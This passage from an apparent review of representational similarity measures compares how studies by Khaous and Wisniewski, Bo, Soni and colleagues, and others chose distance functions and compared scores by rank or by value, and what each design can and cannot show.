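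Some standards also include their own similarity function. Khaous and Wisniewski had to choose a distance for the formant plane before they could score any model, and a different distance would have changed the answer they treated as correct. They could have used their data to find the function that best recovers the vowel geometry from the models' activations, but they did not, because they expected the answer to depend on which vowels they included. Their study therefore measures how much the choice of function matters but does not identify the best one.

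In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) tested whether image networks with similar activations also make similar predictions. Among the measures they tried on 19 networks, linear CKA and Procrustes distance, which rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible, agreed best with the networks' behaviour. But they compared complete measures, so the results can't show what the similarity function alone contributes. Their version of RSA differs from linear CKA both in how it fills the similarity matrices and in how it compares them.

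What a study can show also depends on whether it compares scores by rank or by value. Parupudi, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, and Khaous and Wisniewski all compared scores by rank, so their main results can't distinguish the RBF kernel from Euclidean distance or show which bandwidth is best. Mehrer and colleagues correlated the distances themselves, so replacing Euclidean distance with an RBF kernel could have changed their figures, by an amount that depends on the bandwidth.
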